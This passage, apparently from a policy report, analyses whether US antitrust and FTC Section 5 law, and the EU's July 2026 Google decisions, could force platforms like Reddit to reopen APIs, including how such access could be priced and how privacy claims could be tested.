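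Judges have read the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition more narrowly than the statute's wording suggests. In 1980 the appeals court in New York overturned an FTC order against the publisher of the *Official Airline Guide*, which had a monopoly in printed flight schedules. The FTC had objected that the guide listed connecting flights for large airlines but not for small commuter airlines. The court held that even a monopolist may decide whom to deal with if it does not aim to restrain competition or expand its monopoly. The FTC could try to distinguish the ruling because Reddit competed with Apollo, whereas the guide's publisher did not run an airline. Still, the ruling makes it harder to argue that restricting access to data is an unfair method of competition.

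Four years later, in *E.I. du Pont de Nemours v. FTC* (1984), the same court rejected an FTC case against makers of petrol additives that had followed similar pricing practices without agreeing to do so. It required some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. A platform that wants to cover its costs or sell data to AI companies has an independent business reason. Section 5 might reach platforms without a monopoly, but that ruling would still protect many of them.

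### The FTC's current position

The FTC has changed its policy on Section 5 twice in ten years. A 2015 statement tied unfair methods of competition to ordinary antitrust analysis. In July 2021, the agency voted three to two to withdraw it, with Commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson opposed (FTC, 2021). In November 2022, the FTC issued a new statement claiming its "full statutory authority". The new statement covers coercive and exploitative conduct and does not always require the agency to define a market or prove market power.

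Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, argued in *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition* (2022) that no precedent justified importing the Sherman Act's tests wholesale into Section 5. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) that terms in the FTC's 2022 policy statement, such as "coercive", are too vague to follow and discourage legitimate competition. The Chamber also confirms that the statement was still in effect in April 2026, more than a year after the change of administration.

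The FTC's present leaders have different priorities. In March 2026 Ferguson urged enforcers to use consumer-protection law more, because he considers it simpler, cheaper and quicker than antitrust. He also told Congress that the FTC is "not a general economic regulator", according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2026). Setting fair terms for APIs across the industry would look much like economic regulation.

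Meador is closer to Sharma. In March he described economically coercive practices as unfair methods under Section 5 and listed undue restrictions on "critical data inputs" among the concerns raised by AI. According to Keith (2026), in *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*, he said in September that the FTC had neglected Section 5 by preferring cases it could easily win, and that it should use the law on evolving market practices. He wants individual cases to establish clearer rules, much as Sharma proposed. But Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority* notes that the agency has rarely used this power over the decades, and a commissioner's speech does not commit the FTC to a case.

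The President now has more influence over that choice. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected commissioners from removal without cause, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Meador welcomes the accountability. The risk for developers is that a theory of unfair API terms could come and go with each administration, or depend on the platform's relations with the White House.

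### Which gaps could Section 5 close?

| Alleged gap | Main source | What Section 5 could change |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow duty to deal | Precedent | Allows a different test, but the airline guide ruling protects many refusals |
| Closing after inviting developers in | Precedent for honest changes; proof for false promises | Covers deceptive promises without proof of monopoly |
| Harm to contributors | Proof | Little, unless the platform misled them or treated them unfairly |
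| Platforms below monopoly size | Wording of Section 2 | Has no monopoly requirement |
| Slow cases | Proof and enforcement | Lets the FTC challenge past conduct in its own proceedings, though these also take time |

Sharma's proposal is most persuasive for broken promises and for platforms that are powerful but not monopolists. If a company told developers that its API would stay open while planning to close it, the FTC could call that deceptive without defining a market. The proposal is least persuasive when a platform charges more, gives notice and has a plausible reason, which is how Reddit would describe what it did in 2023.

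General rules would be harder to obtain than individual orders. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on most non-compete clauses in employment contracts, holding that the agency could not issue binding rules on unfair methods of competition. The FTC later dropped its appeal. An FTC rule on API access would be open to the same challenge.

Developers also cannot bring these cases themselves, because only the FTC can enforce Section 5. If Selig had thought Reddit's fees unfair, he could have complained to the agency, but it would have needed the staff, money and willingness to act before his app closed a month later.

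## What access could be ordered, and at what price?

If a developer won an antitrust case over an API, the judge would still have to set the terms of access. An order to "reopen the API" would achieve little if the platform could then supply week-old posts, allow only ten requests a minute or charge more than any developer could pay. The order would have to specify which data the platform must supply and to whom, how fresh the data must be, what recipients may do with it and what they pay. Someone would also have to check that both sides comply.

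The most detailed recent examples are an American judgment and two DMA decisions, all against Google. They concern search data and Android phone functions, not posts on social networks.

### The American judgment against Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers billions of dollars under exclusive agreements that made it the default search engine and kept queries from its rivals. Google trains one ranking system on 13 months of query and click data, an amount that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect.

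Google broke the law through its agreements, not by refusing to share data. In September 2025 Judge Mehta ordered it to share some of its data anyway, because its data advantage was partly a "fruit" of those agreements. The same reasoning could help a developer if a social network unlawfully stopped its customers from dealing with rivals. A judge might then order the network to share data as a remedy, even if closing its API was lawful.

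Mehta required Google to give "Qualified Competitors" a one-time copy of certain information from its index of web pages. Google must also give them data on what people searched for, which results they saw and what they clicked, at least twice and up to a cap. It does not have to share its ranking models or its scores for the quality and popularity of web pages. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, Google may charge only the extra cost of supplying the data (its marginal cost).

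Mehta refused several other requests for lack of evidence. The enforcers had not shown that the data used to train Google's Gemini models gave it an advantage over other chatbots, or that sharing advertising data would increase competition. They also asked him to make Google share its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. They argued that businesses send Google details such as opening hours because it has the most users. Mehta thought the link between that popularity and the unlawful agreements was too remote. A social network could make the same argument about its archive, since people may have posted there because their friends did, regardless of how the network later treated developers.

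Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, argued that forced sharing weakens the incentive to innovate for both Google and its rivals. The enforcers' economist, Tasneem Chipty, replied that rivals would still need to differ from Google to attract users. Mehta found the concern real but overstated, and limited the releases partly to prevent free-riding.

The limits may also weaken the remedy. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, worries that Mehta cut back the enforcers' proposals so far that they may no longer work. One study he cited estimated that full access to Google's data on rare queries would raise the share of Bing's desktop users who click a result from 23.5% to 24.8%, and would barely change Bing's market share. The study did not cover phones, where Bing is much further behind, and smaller search engines might gain more.

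A Qualified Competitor must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no national security risk and show that it plans to invest and compete. Google wanted recipients to prove every year that they still met these conditions, which the enforcers called unnecessary red tape. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with Google, reasoning that an audit might discover misuse only after a recipient had exposed users' data. A technical committee helps the enforcers supervise the judgment, which lasts six years.

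Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the D.C. Circuit to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, October 2026). If Google succeeds, the data-sharing order will be overturned too. The Justice Department and Google jointly requested oral argument as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing in the trial court about what the remedies require (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

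### The European decisions of July 2026

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted two binding decisions on how Google must meet its existing duties under the DMA. One covers search data, which Google had offered to license since 2024. PPC Land, which examined most of the Commission's reasoning, reports that only one company had taken a licence and it had bought only a small sample.

Google's privacy filter released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words, which removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Rivals seldom see rare queries, so those are the ones they most need. The data was also about four and a half months old on average, and a full quarterly file cost up to €9.9 million.

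The Commission's method checks the parts of a query instead of the whole. Suppose one person searches for "quiet dentist Dundrum evening appointments". Google's filter would drop the query because nobody else typed it. Under the Commission's method, it can pass if each of its words has appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in users. A query containing a little-known person's full name would normally fail. The Commission estimates that this test removes between 10% and 20% of unique queries.

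Google must also remove account details and the time of day, and put each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same language, location and type of device. It may link no more than three related queries by one person, because longer histories can reveal who someone is even without a name. In 2006 AOL released search logs that identified users by number instead of name, and reporters identified one woman by combining her searches about her health, her town and people with her surname.

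For up to five years, recipients get daily batches of data that are at least a week old. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, recipients include AI chatbots with search functions, but each recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other datasets and may use it only to improve search, not to train general-purpose AI models. An independent auditor checks each recipient's safeguards before it receives any data, again within six months, and then every year.

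Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, objected that "Europeans' private searches would be exposed to unfamiliar companies", as quoted in AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android to rival AI companies* (2026). Google had also told journalists that its security team needed less than two hours to link queries in the draft dataset to named users. The Commission replied that Google had spent at least two months on testing, with 10 to 15 engineers, and had selected worst cases. Google's tests also left out the contracts and security controls that recipients must accept. The Commission still tightened the draft, partly by enlarging the groups of users.

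The Commission set the price at Google's extra cost of sharing the data plus a reasonable return on the capital it uses to do so. Google may add a margin in exceptional cases, for example when the recipient is as large as a gatekeeper. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports DuckDuckGo's complaint that recipients face outside audits while Google reports its own costs. The Commission may audit those costs but is not required to.

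The other decision gives rival AI assistants access to functions of Android phones. From July 2027 users will be able to wake their chosen assistant by voice and have it book a taxi through another app, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The DMA requires this access to be free, unlike access to search data.

| | US judgment | EU search decision |
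|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Remedy for monopolisation | Duty imposed on a gatekeeper |
| Freshness | At least two releases of user data, up to a cap | Daily batches, at least seven days old |
| Duration | Six years | Up to five years for each recipient |
| Price | Marginal cost | Extra cost plus a capped return |
| Supervision | Enforcers and a technical committee | The Commission and independent auditors |

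Neither order would work unchanged for an app that displays posts. Week-old queries can still help improve a search engine, but few people would use an app to read week-old posts.

### Four prices for one API

Suppose a dominant social network must reopen its API to a reading app with 200,000 users. Each user generates 300 requests a day, for a total of 1.8 billion in a 30-day month. The app earns $1.50 a month per user, or $300,000 in total.

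Serving 1,000 requests costs the network two cents, so the app's requests cost it $36,000 a month. The network also spends $100,000 on staff and security for the API and needs a return of $10,000 on the equipment. It divides this $110,000 equally among ten developers, so the app's share is $11,000 and its total cost is $47,000.

The network charged five cents per 1,000 requests before it closed the API. AI companies now pay it 50 cents per 1,000 for the same posts.

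| Pricing method | App pays per month | Per user | App has left | Network's result after $47,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0 | $0 | $300,000 | −$47,000 |
| Cost of serving requests | $47,000 | $0.24 | $253,000 | $0 |
| Earlier price | $90,000 | $0.45 | $210,000 | +$43,000 |
| Market licence fee | $900,000 | $4.50 | −$600,000 | +$853,000 |

The app has to pay its own staff out of what is left, and it could not stay open at the licence fee.

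A price of zero is the easiest to supervise because nobody has to calculate it. It also prevents the platform from disguising a refusal as a fee, as the Commission believed Meta did when it charged AI assistants on WhatsApp. But a developer who pays nothing has little reason to avoid wasteful requests, so the judge would need to set a rate limit. A price of zero is easier to defend when each extra user costs the platform little or the outside app benefits the platform.

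Charging for the cost of service avoids a subsidy, but a judge must decide which costs count and how to divide them. If one of the ten developers had only 2,000 users, its requests would cost $360 a month, but it would also pay the same $11,000 share as everyone else. The total, about $5.68 per user, would be more than the licence fee. Dividing shared costs by volume would protect small developers. The Commission instead divides Google's shared costs equally among recipients, which is simpler but favours large ones.

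The network would object that this price ignores its lost advertising. If it could earn $1 a month from each of the app's users on its own app, it would want another $200,000, bringing the price to $247,000. Economists call this method the efficient component pricing rule. It leaves the network no worse off for letting in a competitor, but it preserves any monopoly profit the network was making. The $247,000 figure is also correct only if all 200,000 people would return to the official app. If only half would, the lost advertising is $100,000 and the price falls to $147,000.

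One advantage of the earlier price is that the network once chose it. A judge can also restore it quickly, which makes it useful for a temporary order while the case continues. It becomes less reliable over several years, because the network may have set it low to attract developers or its costs may have changed. The earlier price is zero if the API used to be free, as Reddit's was.

A market licence fee is what a willing buyer pays for the data. Google favoured this approach in the European case and compared its search data with several commercial products. The results ranged from relatively small sums to between $20 billion and $25 billion, so the choice of comparison would have decided the price. The Commission thought that one of Google's comparisons, the price of supplying search results to other search engines, probably reflected weak competition. A fee that a dominant platform negotiates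 for its users' posts reflects weak competition too.

The price should also depend on how the data is used. A reading app shows each post once to someone who might reply to it, so cost is the better starting point for its price. An AI company that wants the whole archive takes a copy it can keep using, and it has a weaker claim to a cost-based price because other AI companies already pay for similar licences. The judge would still need to check whether those buyers paid extra to shut out competitors.

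### Why Facebook restricted its API

Platforms have had good reasons to restrict APIs, as the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed most famously. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook's API then let an app collect data on a user's friends as well as the user. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook estimated in 2018 that the data covered up to 87 million people, more than 300 for each person who installed the quiz.

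The friends had not installed the app. Facebook could switch off the app's access but not retrieve data already copied. It asked for the copies to be deleted and accepted written assurances that they had been. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had misled users about their control over their data.

Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would stop giving apps this data about friends, but it allowed existing apps another year. Under the new rules, an app could receive data only about a user's friends who also used the app. If a woman with 300 friends joined an app that 12 of them already used, the app would receive data about 12 friends instead of 300. This protects the other 288, but it also makes growth harder for a new social app, because most of its potential users have not joined yet.

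A judge could reduce that conflict by letting the woman invite friends through the platform. Facebook would deliver the invitations, and the new app would learn a friend's identity only if that friend accepted. The app could reach all 300 people without receiving a list. Facebook would need to limit repeated invitations, and the judge would need to prevent Facebook from using those limits to block competitors.

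### Designing access around privacy

Researchers, AI developers and reading apps need different data, so an order can treat them differently. Public posts are the easiest to share, since anyone can already read them. But a person who doesn't mind strangers reading one comment may object to a company combining ten years of comments into a profile. An order could let an app display posts but forbid it to build profiles or sell copies of the posts.

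Private messages need stricter rules. A user can reasonably ask to read her messages in another app, but that app then has to handle what her friends wrote. Her consent does not mean they agreed to let it use their messages for advertising or to train an AI model. The order could let the app show her the messages but forbid every other use.

An app that fetches posts as people read them can easily honour deletions, because a deleted post disappears the next time the app requests it. A company that stores an archive needs a regular list of deletions and a deadline for acting on them. In its lawsuit against Anthropic, Reddit said its licensees use a "compliance API" that notifies them when users delete posts. A developer can remove a post from its training data, but removing the post's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder. An order could therefore allow access for display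 while leaving training to separate licences.

Anonymisation helps less with posts than with searches. Queries can help improve a search engine even when the users are anonymous, but readers of a social network want to know who is speaking. Removing the author's name also does little if someone can find the original post by searching for its text. In comments on the draft European decision, Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, warned that the anonymisation method might not be enough in other circumstances. The rules anonymise only the person who searched, and EU privacy law still protects other people whose names appear in the data.

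### Telling a real reason from a pretext

A platform's privacy argument deserves scrutiny when its rule does not match the risk it cites. Under Facebook's 2013 rule against apps that duplicated its core products, a chess app could still obtain a list of a user's friends, but Circle lost access. The list is equally sensitive in either company's hands, so privacy alone does not explain the rule. Privacy better explains the 2014 limit on friends' data, because that limit applied to apps whether or not they competed with Facebook.

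A judge should also ask who received exceptions. Internal documents that a British parliamentary committee published in 2018 showed that Facebook let selected companies keep some access to friends' data after the 2014 change. Facebook said the exceptions covered lists of friends rather than their private information. Exceptions do not prove that the rule was a pretext, but the platform should be able to explain what made the favoured companies safer. The rule protects revenue rather than privacy if the only explanation is that those companies paid.

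Paid access sometimes protects privacy, because a paying customer may sign a contract that requires audits and data deletion. The judge can test whether privacy explains a refusal by asking whether the excluded developer could have had the same contract. If a reading app offers to accept every safeguard that applies to an AI licensee and the platform still refuses access, the platform needs a reason other than privacy.

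The date when a platform first recorded a concern is also useful evidence. Engineers' reports of misuse from before a competitor appeared are more persuasive than a privacy memo that lawyers wrote after the lawsuit began. But a platform may discover a real danger late and may also be pleased that fixing it hurts a rival. Mixed motives are common, so the judge should consider what the restriction does as well as why the platform adopted it.

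Independent testing can settle part of the dispute. In the European search case, the Commission's experts tried to link separate queries back to the same user, which let the Commission compare Google's privacy claims with measured risks. A judge could appoint an expert to run similar tests on an API and order only the access that passes them. In 2013, a judge might have let Facebook keep friends' private information closed to every app but required it to let Circle use the same friend-finding tool as the chess app.
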